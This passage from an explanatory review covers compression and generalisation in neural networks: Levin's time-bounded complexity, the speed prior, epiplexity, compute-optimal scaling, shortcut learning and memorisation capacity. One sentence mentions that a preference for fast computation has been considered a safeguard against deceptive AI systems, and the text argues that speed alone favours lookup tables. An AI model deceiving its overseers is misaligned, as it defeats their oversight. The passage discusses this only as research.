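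In another experiment, a simulated cheetah earned reward for moving forward. With ordinary training, it often learned odd ways of moving, such as tumbling or sliding on its back. Networks generated from a description about a fifth of the original size learned only conventional running. When Shuvaev and colleagues increased gravity by 50 per cent, these networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than the uncompressed ones. The odd movements worked poorly in stronger gravity, so the uncompressed networks had to unlearn them. This is better evidence for generalisation than the image results, although the learning curves came from only four training runs.

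Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics from Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, used a limit on description length to explain how people make decisions. They trained networks on many tasks that involved choosing the better of two options, given several attributes of each, so that the networks learned a general procedure for approaching new tasks. They limited the number of bits in that procedure.

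The networks learned simple strategies that psychologists had already proposed for people. When they had information about which attributes mattered most, they based the decision on a single attribute. When they had information only about whether each attribute counted for or against an option, they gave all the attributes equal weight. With neither kind of information, they combined several attributes with different weights. Three experiments with human participants supported the prediction that people would do the same.

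## What changes when the learner can compute only so much?

The shortest program for a task can be useless if it takes too long to run. Kolmogorov complexity counts only a program's length, so by that measure a 200-bit program that needs 2²⁰⁰ steps is better than a 300-bit program that needs about a thousand. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, the shorter program would take more than 10²⁴ times the age of the universe. Limits on computation therefore change which solution is best for a learner and which data look random to it.

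### Counting time in bits

The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that charges for running time as well as length:

Kt(x) = min over programs p that print x of [length of p + log₂(steps p takes)]

A 300-bit program that takes 2¹⁰ steps scores 300 + 10 = 310, while a 200-bit program that takes 2²⁰⁰ steps scores 200 + 200 = 400. The longer program is preferred because its score is lower. Doubling a program's running time raises its score by one, the same as adding one bit to its length.

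This trade-off between program length and running time comes from searching through programs by brute force. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a search that works in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of up to i bits and gives 2^(i−L) steps to each program of length L. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so each one gets half as many steps. A program that takes t steps to produce its output therefore finishes in the first phase where i is at least L + log₂ t. Levin's measure for an output x thus indicates how long the search takes to find x.

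Completing the first 20 phases takes about 40 million steps, and each further phase slightly more than doubles the total. Every phase ends after a known number of steps, so Levin's measure is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity. But no real search could get close to a score of 310, so a learner would need a better way to find the 300-bit program.

### The speed prior

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this search into a prediction method called the speed prior. Like Solomonoff's method, it averages over all programs that reproduce the data so far, but it gives slow programs less weight. Filan and colleagues show that a program of length L that takes t steps gets a weight of about 2^(−2L)/t. They also propose a variant with a weight of 2^(−L)/t, which follows Levin's measure exactly.

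Schmidhuber's version penalises length twice as heavily as the variant does, so despite its name it can favour the slower of two programs. It gives the fast 300-bit program a weight of about 2⁻⁶¹⁰ and the slow 200-bit program about 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, roughly a thousand times as much. The variant gives them weights of 2⁻³¹⁰ and 2⁻⁴⁰⁰, so it strongly favours the fast program.

Slow programs lose influence under both priors as the data grow. Suppose one program prints n symbols in n steps and another needs 2ⁿ steps. Each new symbol roughly halves the slow program's weight relative to the fast one's, so the slow program eventually has less weight, however much shorter it is.

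Filan and colleagues proved the first general guarantees for such predictors. They showed that if a program can generate a sequence in polynomial time, the number of wrong predictions grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Polynomial time means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. For sequences with some randomness, they proved a similar guarantee for their variant but left the question open for Schmidhuber's prior.

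Neither method is practical. Putnam's argument against computable universal predictors also applies under a time limit, so a predictor that learns everything that fast programs can generate must be slow. No polynomial-time program can closely approximate either prior.

### Why speed alone favours a table

If only speed counted, a lookup table would often beat a rule. A program that stores 4,704 entries of the modulo-97 table in sorted order can find any of them in at most 13 yes-or-no comparisons, because 2¹³ is more than 4,704. It needs no more comparisons for x³ + xy² + y than for x + y, although the first takes several multiplications to calculate. The table's speed advantage grows as the rule gets harder to compute, but the table contains no answers for new cases.

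Counting description length as well as running time reverses the result. The table takes about 31,000 bits, so Levin's measure favours a 300-bit rule unless the rule needs more than about 2³⁰⁷⁰⁰ steps. The table is fast only on a computer that can jump straight to any entry, since reading the whole table first would take at least 31,000 steps. The weakness of selecting for speed alone matters beyond arithmetic because some researchers have considered a preference for fast computation as a safeguard against deceptive AI systems.

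### Epiplexity

Levin's measure puts a price on time, but a learner often has a fixed limit instead. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, published in January 2026, Finzi and colleagues ask how much structure a learner can find in data within such a limit. They consider every program P that can both generate data and calculate their probability within a time limit T. Among these programs, they choose the one that minimises

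length of P + average of −log₂ P(X)

where X is the data and the average is over everything the source might produce. This is the two-part code of MDL with a time limit. The length of the chosen program is the data's *epiplexity*, the structure that the learner can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains random for that learner.

For 4,704 labels from the modulo-97 table, a learner with enough time to run the rule finds about 300 bits of structure and no randomness. If the labels were random, the best program would be a very short one that gives every answer the same probability, and nearly all of the labels' 31,000 bits would count as randomness. Epiplexity is high only when a long program shortens the description of the data by more bits than the program itself contains.

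### Randomness made by a short program

A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin tosses. Cryptography relies on such generators, although nobody has proved that they exist. Suppose one turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The seed and the generator together form a short description of the output, and the generator runs quickly, so the output's Kolmogorov complexity and Levin's measure are both low. A learner that sees only the output cannot quickly use this description.

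Finzi and colleagues prove that for any learner limited to polynomial time,

time-bounded entropy > n − 2 − nε and epiplexity ≤ c + nε

where n is the length of the output and c is a constant. The small number ε is the most by which any fast test can tell the generator's output from coin tosses.

The proof turns a good predictor into such a test. Suppose a fast program gives some strings a probability of at least 2^(−(n−t)), saving at least t bits on each. Probabilities add up to 1, so there are at most 2^(n−t) such strings, and n coin tosses produce one of them with probability at most 2^(−t). If the generator produced them noticeably more often, checking for them would distinguish its output from coin tosses, which no fast test can do. The learner therefore saves almost nothing on average. A program that gives every string the same probability needs only n + c bits in total, so the best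 program must also be short.

Under Shannon's theory of information, a fixed calculation cannot add information to its input. For this learner, however, the generator turned 256 bits of randomness into nearly a million, while adding almost no structure. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that there are sources whose epiplexity grows without limit, but they prove only that it grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. Estimated epiplexity for real text grows much faster.

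### Gliders instead of rules

Other short programs produce structure as well as randomness. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. This rule produces gliders, small patterns that move one cell diagonally every four steps.

A tighter limit on computation can make the best description longer. In Conway's Game of Life, a learner with enough time can find where a glider will be after 4,000 steps by applying the rule 4,000 times, which takes 16 billion cell updates on a board of 2,000 by 2,000 cells. A learner with less time can recognise the glider and move it 1,000 cells diagonally, provided nothing is in its way. But it needs a longer program, because it has to store a catalogue of patterns, their speeds and the results of their collisions.

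Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life behaves this way under their formal definition, but they tested the idea on simpler systems. In these, a row of cells changes by a rule that sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits specify any of them. The researchers trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Rule 15 produced a simple pattern with little structure or randomness, which the transformers learned quickly. Rule 30 produced output that they could not learn to predict at all. On rule 54, the transformers kept improving with more computation, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

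In another experiment with rule 54, some transformers predicted the state after 64 steps directly, while others first wrote down intermediate states. With a small compute budget, direct prediction gave the shorter total description, and its epiplexity grew as the budget increased. Above a certain budget, transformers that wrote down every fourth state suddenly did better, and both the total description length and the epiplexity fell sharply. Writing down fewer states than that did not help.

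Judging from the description lengths, Finzi and colleagues think the direct predictors had learned moving patterns and the others had learned to apply the rule repeatedly. They expect such sudden drops to be unusual, because more computation normally reveals more structure in natural data.

A learner may also need procedures that the program behind the data never used. The author of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first, but a reader has to work out who it is from the clues. In one experiment, a program drew a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols follows which, then used it to generate a sequence of 512 symbols. A network that saw only part of the table had to predict the sequence by reading some probabilities from the table and estimating the rest from the symbols so far. Epiplexity was higher in this case than when the table was fully visible or fully hidden, because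 the network needed both procedures.

### Does the order of the data matter?

The order in which a learner predicts two things can greatly affect their total information when computation is limited, though it makes no difference when computation is unlimited. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard.

Finzi and colleagues used chess games to test the effect of data order. They trained transformers with 1 million to 160 million parameters on about 5 billion characters of game records, comparing records that gave the moves and then the final position with records that gave the final position first. A network can work out the final position by following the moves, but recovering the moves from the position is harder. Putting the position first made the data harder to predict and raised the epiplexity. With small training budgets,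 the difference disappeared.

They then fine-tuned networks with 10 million parameters on 50,000 examples of two other tasks. On difficult chess puzzles, the two orders gave similar accuracy. When the task was to sort positions into nine classes by which side was ahead and by how much, the networks that had trained with the position first were clearly more accurate. A network can therefore learn more that is useful for other tasks from data it predicts less well.

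### Text and images

The same paper compares web text, chess games and small greyscale images in the style of CIFAR10. Finzi and colleagues estimated how networks of up to 160 million parameters would describe 5 billion tokens (single characters or pixels) of each kind of data within 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess, although the images contained the most information in total. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random to the networks, and most of that was the exact brightness of individual pixels.

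For larger datasets, they estimated epiplexity from published measurements of how a model's loss falls as its training data grow, using a prequential code. With unlimited computation, their formula for a dataset of D tokens is

epiplexity = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls. Their fitted values give the following estimates for a trillion tokens:

| Data | Epiplexity, in bits | Share of all information |
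|---|---|---|
| Text | 90 billion | 3% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 5 billion | 0.15% |
| Images, as a 32 × 32 grid of learned codes | 14 billion | 0.3% |

The learned codes in the last row summarise image content, so the network models less of the exact pixel detail. The large difference between the two image rows shows that the estimate depends on the data encoding. Prequential estimates are also usually several times higher than those from the more rigorous requential code, although the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

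Finzi and colleagues suggest that epiplexity helps explain why training on text improves performance on a wider range of other tasks than training on images does. They stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer to any particular task, because it measures how much structure a network learns, regardless of what that structure is about. A network could learn a lot about chess openings without getting better at translating French.

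The evidence linking epiplexity to transfer is still thin. Besides the chess experiment, Finzi and colleagues cite a method that favours training text on which the loss is falling fastest. In earlier experiments, this method had improved the average performance of 1.3-billion-parameter models on seven tasks, and Finzi and colleagues found that it also raised the estimated epiplexity. These comparisons cover only a few datasets, and other differences between the datasets could explain the results.

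*Financial Epiplexity* (July 2026) applies epiplexity to financial markets. A risk model can learn something useful from a simulated crisis even if the simulator contains no randomness, because the model receives only the price paths and has to discover the patterns in them. According to the paper, the epiplexity can collapse if the learner also receives the simulator's code. This should happen only if the learner has time to run the code. For example, someone who knows the rule of the Game of Life but cannot compute thousands of steps still benefits from learning about gliders.

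### Dividing a training budget

Limits on computation also affect how large a network should be and how long it should train. At the usual 6 operations per parameter per token, training a language model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The same number of operations could train a model twice as large on half as many tokens, with half as many steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind studied this choice in 2022. For a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens, they fitted the loss on new text with a formula of the form

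loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part that no model can remove. The second term falls as the model grows, and the third falls as it trains on more data. The table applies their constants to a budget of 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, with batches of 500,000 tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Steps | Predicted loss, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 200 billion | 400,000 | 3.93 |
| 500 million | 40 billion | 80,000 | 3.66 |
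| 1 billion | 20 billion | 40,000 | 3.65 |
| 2 billion | 10 billion | 20,000 | 3.69 |
| 10 billion | 2 billion | 4,000 | 4.00 |

The smallest model has too few parameters to benefit fully from its long training, and the largest model's training stops long before it has learned all it could. Between 500 million and 2 billion parameters, the choice of size hardly matters. The best model size and the best number of training tokens both grow roughly with the square root of the compute budget, so with a hundred times the computation, the model should be roughly ten times as large and trained on ten times as many tokens.

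*EfficientLLM* (2025) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters, was trained with about the same amount of computation but on only about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than other models trained with similar amounts of computation, including some several times its size.

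In this kind of training, people stop early even though the model is not overfitting and its loss on new text would keep falling. They stop because the computation for a longer run would achieve more if it were used to train a larger model from the start. This calculation leaves out the computation needed to use the model afterwards. Developers who expect heavy use often train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then takes less computation.

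### A guarantee for compute-optimal models

In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi and colleagues derive a bound for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They measure loss in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). With high probability,

loss on new tokens ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

where V is the number of possible tokens and C is approximately (N/D) × b × ln 2. The model stores each parameter in b bits, so C is its description length per training token. Σ measures how unpredictably the loss varies from token to token, and the quantisation gap is the loss added by rounding the parameters. The term √(2C) pays for mixing in some uniform guessing, as in the earlier bounds for language models.

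With 3 bits per parameter and V = 50,000 possible tokens, C is about 0.1 and the bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats. If the training loss is 2 nats, the bound is about 3.8, compared with nearly 11 for random guessing. Most of the 1.8 comes from C ln V. Earlier bounds of this kind multiplied ln V by √C, which is larger than C when C is small. Finzi and colleagues could replace √C with C because they accounted for how much the loss actually varies.

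The formula alone does not show that larger models generalise better. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters and a fixed number of bits per parameter, C barely changes as models grow. The improvement with size comes only from the drop in Σ and the quantisation gap, which together contributed a fraction of a nat in Pythia, a family of models whose training data are public. The researchers left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not quantise properly.

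For the guarantee to keep improving substantially, larger models must store less information per training token. Finzi and colleagues used a prequential code to estimate how much information the Pythia models had absorbed, and found that this information grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. By this estimate, a model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as many tokens, holds about 10 times as much information. However, for all the Pythia models they tested, counting 4 bits per parameter gave a lower total than the prequential estimate. They expect the prequential estimate to become the lower of the two only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters.

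The estimate depends on how the loss falls during training, which Finzi and colleagues do not explain. The bound applies to the rounded and smoothed model and, like the earlier token-level bound, covers only contexts from the training data. It does not guarantee that the model will generate good text, since each token it generates becomes part of the context for the next.

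## When does a learner switch solutions, and when is the simpler one wrong?

The solution with the shortest total description can change as the amount of data grows. In the modulo-97 example, it changed from stored answers to the rule. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this to predict which features of an image a network will rely on. It also shows how a preference for simple solutions can lead to the wrong one.

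### Fixed and running costs

In a two-part code, the bits for the model are a fixed cost, and the bits for correcting its predictions are a running cost. For N examples,

total bits = model bits + N × bits per example

Suppose a network has to sort photographs from two nature reserves into water birds and land birds. It could use any of these solutions:

- A shortcut checks only whether there is water in the background. A shortcut is a simple feature that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when conditions change, for example when someone photographs a duck on a lawn.
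- A robust rule looks at the bird's bill and feet, which works anywhere.
- An environment-specific rule also recognises each reserve from small details of the photographs, and uses what is typical of that reserve to settle the unclear cases.

The costs in this table are invented for illustration.

| Solution | Model bits | Bits per example | Total for 1,000 examples | Total for 20,000 | Total for 200,000 |
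|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Robust rule | 1,100 | 0.05 | 1,150 | 2,100 | 11,100 |
| Environment-specific rule | 5,100 | 0 | 5,100 | 5,100 | 5,100 |

Two solutions have the same total description length when the number of examples equals the extra model bits divided by the bits saved per example. The robust rule takes 1,000 bits more than the shortcut and saves 0.25 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description after 4,000 examples. The environment-specific rule takes another 4,000 bits and saves a further 0.05 bits per example, so it gives a shorter total description than the robust rule after 80,000. The robust rule gives the shortest total description only between these two points, a range that Marty and colleagues call a robustness window.

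The window would disappear if the robust rule took more than about 4,270 bits. The robust rule would then never give the shortest total description, and the best solution would change directly from the shortcut to the environment-specific rule at about 16,700 examples. With fewer than about 140 examples, using no rule and sending each label at 1 bit would give the shortest description. Marty and colleagues therefore regard memorisation as the rational choice when data are very scarce.

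The upper end of the window is more surprising, because beyond it more data lead the learner away from a rule that works everywhere. The learner's error on new photographs from the same two reserves would fall, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the problem. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting data can act as regularisation here, but this would be hard to use in practice because one would have to know where the window ends.

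They also suggest that earlier training on varied data can help by reducing the number of bits needed to learn a robust rule. If such training cut this fixed number from 1,100 to 350, the robust rule would need fewer total bits than the shortcut after 1,000 examples instead of 4,000.

### When no amount of data removes a shortcut

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) had already shown how strongly networks can prefer simple features in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They built datasets in which several features predicted the label, some simpler than others. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes using that feature alone.

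On two artificial datasets, networks of several designs relied only on the simplest feature. Scrambling that feature reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complex features did not affect it. Increasing the number of complex features in the data did not reduce the networks' reliance on the simplest one.

The two-part code would favour the same choice. If the simplest feature already predicts every label, a more complex feature takes more bits to describe and saves none in encoding the labels, so more data of the same kind never justify a switch. In the bird example, if every water bird in the training set had water behind it and no land bird did, the shortcut would need no extra bits to encode the labels. The robust rule could give a shorter total code only if the training set also included water birds without water behind them or land birds with it.

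A preference for simplicity can also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that this can happen even in balanced data, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

These effects are difficult to study in ordinary photographs because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. As Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, researchers have therefore used semi-synthetic data, whose features are easier to define.

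### Digits, colours and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested their account on a version of Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with added colours. The network had to decide whether a digit was 5 or higher. The images were split between two environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some experiments also added a watermark, a column of 32 black or white pixels at the edge of the image. Each environment had its own set of random watermarks.

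In the first experiment, three quarters of the images came from one environment and there were no watermarks. Colour alone gave the correct label 75 per cent of the time, while the shape of the digit always determined it. Sending a label takes 0.81 bits with the best use of colour, 1 bit with guessing and none with perfect recognition of the digit's shape. Networks trained on few images relied mainly on colour, while those trained on many relied on shape.

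In the second experiment, the environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. Marty and colleagues also flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so a network that classified digits perfectly by shape would reach only 85 per cent accuracy. The colours followed the flipped labels, so a network that could identify the environment from the watermark could work out every label from the colour. This required learning which environment each of 100 arbitrary patterns belonged to. Networks relied most on shape when trained on a moderate number of images and switched to the watermarks when trained on many more.

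To predict the switching points, the researchers trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative. They used the prequential regret, the extra bits a network needs while it is still learning, to estimate the fixed part of each solution's description length. They did the same for partly trained networks, such as one that recognises digits only roughly. They then calculated which solution would have the shortest total description at each dataset size.

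To find the actual switching points, they trained networks on all the features together and shuffled one feature at a time across the test images. The more a network's accuracy fell, the more it relied on that feature. Across many settings, the predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.976 and were also close in absolute terms. Making the colours less reliable led networks to stop relying on colour sooner. Adding more watermarks delayed the switch away from shape.

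This is good evidence that the account works for these networks, but the test was designed to suit it. The features were separate, whereas features in ordinary photographs overlap and each may predict the label only partly. The networks also had only two hidden layers, because estimating the fixed part of the description length requires training a new network for every dataset size. Even in this simple setting, the networks moved gradually from one feature to another, although the theory predicts a sudden switch.

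The agreement is also less surprising because of how the researchers measured description length. A feature that a network learns from few examples has a small regret, so it counts as simple by definition. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone predicts which feature it will use. It is weaker evidence that the network is minimising a description length.

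### Learning a task from the prompt

Networks can also switch solutions during a single training run. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied this in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, using small transformers that learn in context. Such networks work out a task from the examples in a prompt, without changing their weights.

They used three kinds of task. For each, they defined a memorising predictor, which stores the tasks used in training, and a generalising predictor, which can handle any task from the same source:

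| Setting | Contents of the prompt | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Balls drawn from one urn | Averages the stored urns, giving more weight to those that fit the draws | Counts the balls of each type and adds one to every count |
| Linear regression | Inputs and outputs that follow one noisy linear rule | Averages the stored rules, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs | Fits a new rule by ridge regression |
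| Classification | Items with yes-or-no labels, then an item without one | Uses the stored labels of similar items from training | Uses the labels of similar items in the prompt |

For example, suppose a memorising predictor has stored two urns, one with 80 per cent red balls and the other with 20 per cent. The prompt comes from a new urn with 60 per cent red balls, and 60 of the 100 balls drawn so far are red. These draws are about a trillion times more likely under the first stored urn than under the second, so the memorising predictor gives the next ball an 80 per cent chance of being red. The generalising predictor calculates (60 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 60 per cent.

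Memorising here means storing tasks, not prompts. The transformers received new sequences at every step, so they could not succeed by remembering old ones. The memorising predictor is the best possible on the training tasks because it gives no weight to any others, yet the transformers often learned to generalise before they memorised.

Wurgaft and colleagues varied the number of different training tasks (the task diversity) from 4 to 4,096. With few tasks, the transformers memorised almost immediately. With many, they often kept generalising for all 100,000 training steps. At intermediate numbers, such as 256 urns, they first generalised and later memorised, so their predictions for new urns improved and then got worse. Singh and colleagues had described this pattern, known as transient generalisation, in 2023.

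### Loss against complexity

To explain the switch, Wurgaft and colleagues treat the transformer's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight of the memorising predictor is

1/(1 + e^(−η))

where

η = γ × N^(1−α) × (L_G − L_M) − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the generalising and memorising predictors on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their estimated description lengths in bits. The researchers fitted the other three numbers, α, β and γ, to the transformers' behaviour. α reduces the value of additional training, because networks use data less efficiently than an ideal learner. β sets how strongly complexity counts, and γ sets how strongly loss counts.

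When η is 0, the predictors have equal weight. The memorising predictor has a weight of 5 per cent when η is −3 and 95 per cent when η is 3. If the memorising predictor has a longer description, η is negative early in training and the transformer generalises. But the memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks, and as N grows, this advantage eventually outweighs the difference in complexity.

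Setting η to 0 gives the number of steps at which the transformer switches:

N* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × (L_G − L_M))]^(1/(1−α))

More tasks delay the switch in two ways. They make the memorising predictor longer, because it has more to store, and they reduce that predictor's advantage in loss, because a large enough collection of urns contains something close to almost any new urn. If α is 0.5, N* grows with the square of the fraction in brackets. If adding tasks then doubles the difference in complexity, the switch comes after four times as many steps. If it also halves the advantage in loss, the switch comes after 16 times as many.

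When there are very few tasks, storing them takes little space, so the memorising predictor has hardly any disadvantage. This is why the generalising phase can be missing.

The formula fitted the transformers well across 72 combinations of task and network settings. In linear regression, it explained on average 97 per cent of the variation in the transformers' predictions. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted its three numbers on 80 per cent of the combinations of training time and task diversity, and checked the fit on the rest. An earlier method, which fitted the weights separately for each of these combinations, would often have needed more than 900 numbers.

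They also tested the prediction that the switching time grows faster than the number of tasks, which here are urns. They trained for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns and for 10 million steps with 512. The switching time did grow faster than the number of urns, although the last two switches came later than the formula predicted.

### More examples, more steps or more tasks?

Marty and colleagues use N for the size of the dataset, and they trained a separate network for each size until its validation loss stopped improving. Wurgaft and colleagues instead use N for the number of steps in a single run, where every step adds new sequences from the same set of tasks.

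Making more passes over a fixed set of examples differs from both cases. For 10,000 bird photographs, the total description length in the example is 1,600 bits with the robust rule, 3,100 with the shortcut and 5,100 with the environment-specific rule. These totals don't change with more passes, so an ideal compressor would never switch rules.

Real networks switch solutions during repeated passes over their training data, both in grokking and when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. The data do not change, so the cause must lie in how training searches for solutions.

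In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an ideal compressor would switch too. The shortest description of a few draws from 256 urns would not list the contents of every urn, but for millions of draws, including that list would make the total description shorter. Memorising the urns is a mistake only if new ones appear later.

New examples of old tasks and examples of new tasks can therefore have opposite effects. In the bird example, suppose the environment-specific rule needs 2,000 extra bits for each reserve. With two reserves, it gives the shortest total description after 80,000 photographs. With 20 reserves, it needs 40,000 extra bits, and if it still saves 0.05 bits per photograph, it does so only after 800,000. Photographs from more reserves would probably also include more birds against unusual backgrounds, which would make the shortcut less useful. Collecting more varied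 data therefore seems a better way to keep a robust rule than limiting the amount of data.

### Do networks behave like ideal compressors?

Wurgaft and colleagues' tests show that an ideal compressor describes their transformers poorly. Without α, the formula predicted much faster memorisation than occurred, and without β, it penalised complexity far too heavily. The formula works only when adjusted for how a particular network learns, and the theory does not predict how large these adjustments should be. For example, wider networks memorised more, and the formula could match this only because the fitted value of β fell as width increased.

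The measure of complexity is also rough. Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the Python code for each predictor, together with any stored tasks, and used the size of the smallest file. But a procedure that is short in Python may be hard for a transformer to implement. In three classification settings, the formula failed to predict that transformers would memorise small numbers of tasks, so they multiplied the size of the generalising predictor's code by five. This improved the fit, but they chose the correction after seeing the results.

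A better test changes how fast a network learns a solution without changing the solution itself. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) did this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. With more than about 94 chains, the transformers learned a general circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and checks what followed them. With fewer, they went on to memorise the chains without learning this circuit.

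Gibson and colleagues then slowed the learning of the general circuit by reducing part of its gradient. This roughly doubled the number of chains needed for the circuit to appear. The intervention did not change what the network could compute, so both solutions had the same losses and description lengths as before. An ideal compressor would therefore have selected the same solution as before, but the transformers did not, so which solution they learned depended partly on which one developed first.

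Capacity may also matter. Gibson and colleagues estimate that above about 7,000 chains, their transformers would not memorise however long they trained, because they could not reliably store so many. They extrapolated this from runs with fewer chains, where switching time grew with the number of chains. Wurgaft and colleagues, however, found that transformers that still generalised well after 100,000 steps were slowly becoming more like the memorising predictor, and they expect most of these transformers to switch eventually.

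Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain transient generalisation as a stage in learning the memorising solution, rather than as competition between two solutions. They analysed kernel regression on the linear regression tasks and found that it learns the memorising predictor in stages, from simple components to complex ones. It first predicts from the average of the training tasks, then learns a component that nearly matches the generalising predictor, and only later learns the components that shift its predictions towards individual training tasks.

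The account also predicts that the number of tasks matters less than their statistics. In one experiment, a network with fixed random features learned from only four carefully chosen tasks in three dimensions. It generalised almost perfectly to new tasks and had still not memorised the four after a billion training sequences.

Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks, adjusting the tasks' kurtosis, which measures how common extreme values are. With ordinary random tasks, the transformers generalised and then memorised. Correcting part of the excess or shortfall in kurtosis delayed memorisation, and correcting all of it kept the transformers generalising until the end of training. The number of tasks stayed the same throughout, and the small differences in the memorising predictor's loss could not explain the delay.

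These experiments cover only linear regression, so they don't show that general solutions are always unfinished versions of memorising ones. But together with Gibson and colleagues' intervention, they suggest that the compression formula fits the timing of the switch but doesn't explain what causes it. Comparing loss and complexity helps predict whether a change in the data will make memorisation more or less likely. To predict when a particular network will switch, we also need to know how quickly gradient descent learns each part of a solution.

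## Do large language models learn general procedures or collections of special cases?

A large language model cannot store all of its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that networks of this type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their example of a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, could then store about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits per training token.

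To predict its training text well, a language model has to use regularities that cover many tokens at once. Much of the text comes from processes with short descriptions, such as grammar, arithmetic and the rules of games. A model that learned these processes could predict a great deal of text using few bits, which is the main reason to expect language models to learn general procedures.

However, partial regularities also save bits, and the model may have room for many of them. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000, and storing the sum of each pair in up to 11 bits would take at most 11 million bits, or about 0.04 per cent of the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. The model could therefore store these sums without learning how to add, even though its limited capacity forces it to compress its text as a whole.

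### How much can a model store?

A model may predict a passage well because it stored the passage or because it learned how such passages usually continue. Morris and colleagues separate the two by comparing the trained model with a reference model that represents the general patterns. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 140, they count the 60-bit difference as *unintended memorisation*. The correct answer to a sum adds nothing to this count if the reference model can predict it as well as the trained model can.

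To measure capacity, they trained networks on random strings, which contain nothing to generalise. The networks had the same design as GPT-2 and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each string had 64 tokens, and each token was one of 2,048 possibilities, so a string contained 704 bits. As they added more strings, the amount a network stored rose and then levelled off. For a network with 6.9 million parameters, it levelled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 strings.

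The networks stored an average of 3.51 bits per parameter when they used 16-bit numbers and 3.83 when they used 32-bit numbers, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. These figures are lower limits on how much the networks could store, because gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the strings.

Other experiments give different values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the method to small transformers trained on random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for artificial facts. A network's capacity seems to depend on its design and on what it stores, but by any of these estimates the 8-billion-parameter model is far too small to store its training text.

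Morris and colleagues then trained models on different amounts of real web text, cut into 64-token passages with all duplicates removed. The loss on new text rose as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity. Once the information exceeded that capacity, the loss fell rapidly and unintended memorisation decreased. With enough data, the models could complete passages from their training set only about as often as passages they had never seen, so even the exact completions came from generalisation.

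Morris and colleagues call this change grokking, although they compared models trained on different amounts of data rather than following one model through a long training run. One theory they suggest is that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them. The timing fits this theory, but a larger dataset also contains more evidence for every general pattern, which should improve predictions even if the theory is wrong.

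A network can also find a rule when it has enough capacity to memorise its training data. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the network that Power and colleagues trained on modular arithmetic could have held about 1.4 million bits, more than 40 times what it needed to store the half of the table it was trained on.

### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Ordinary addition is a good test of how far a language model compresses, because the full procedure is short. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer simple sums without extra training in arithmetic: Llama3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Most of their analysis concerns the smaller Llama3 model, which reads every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token.

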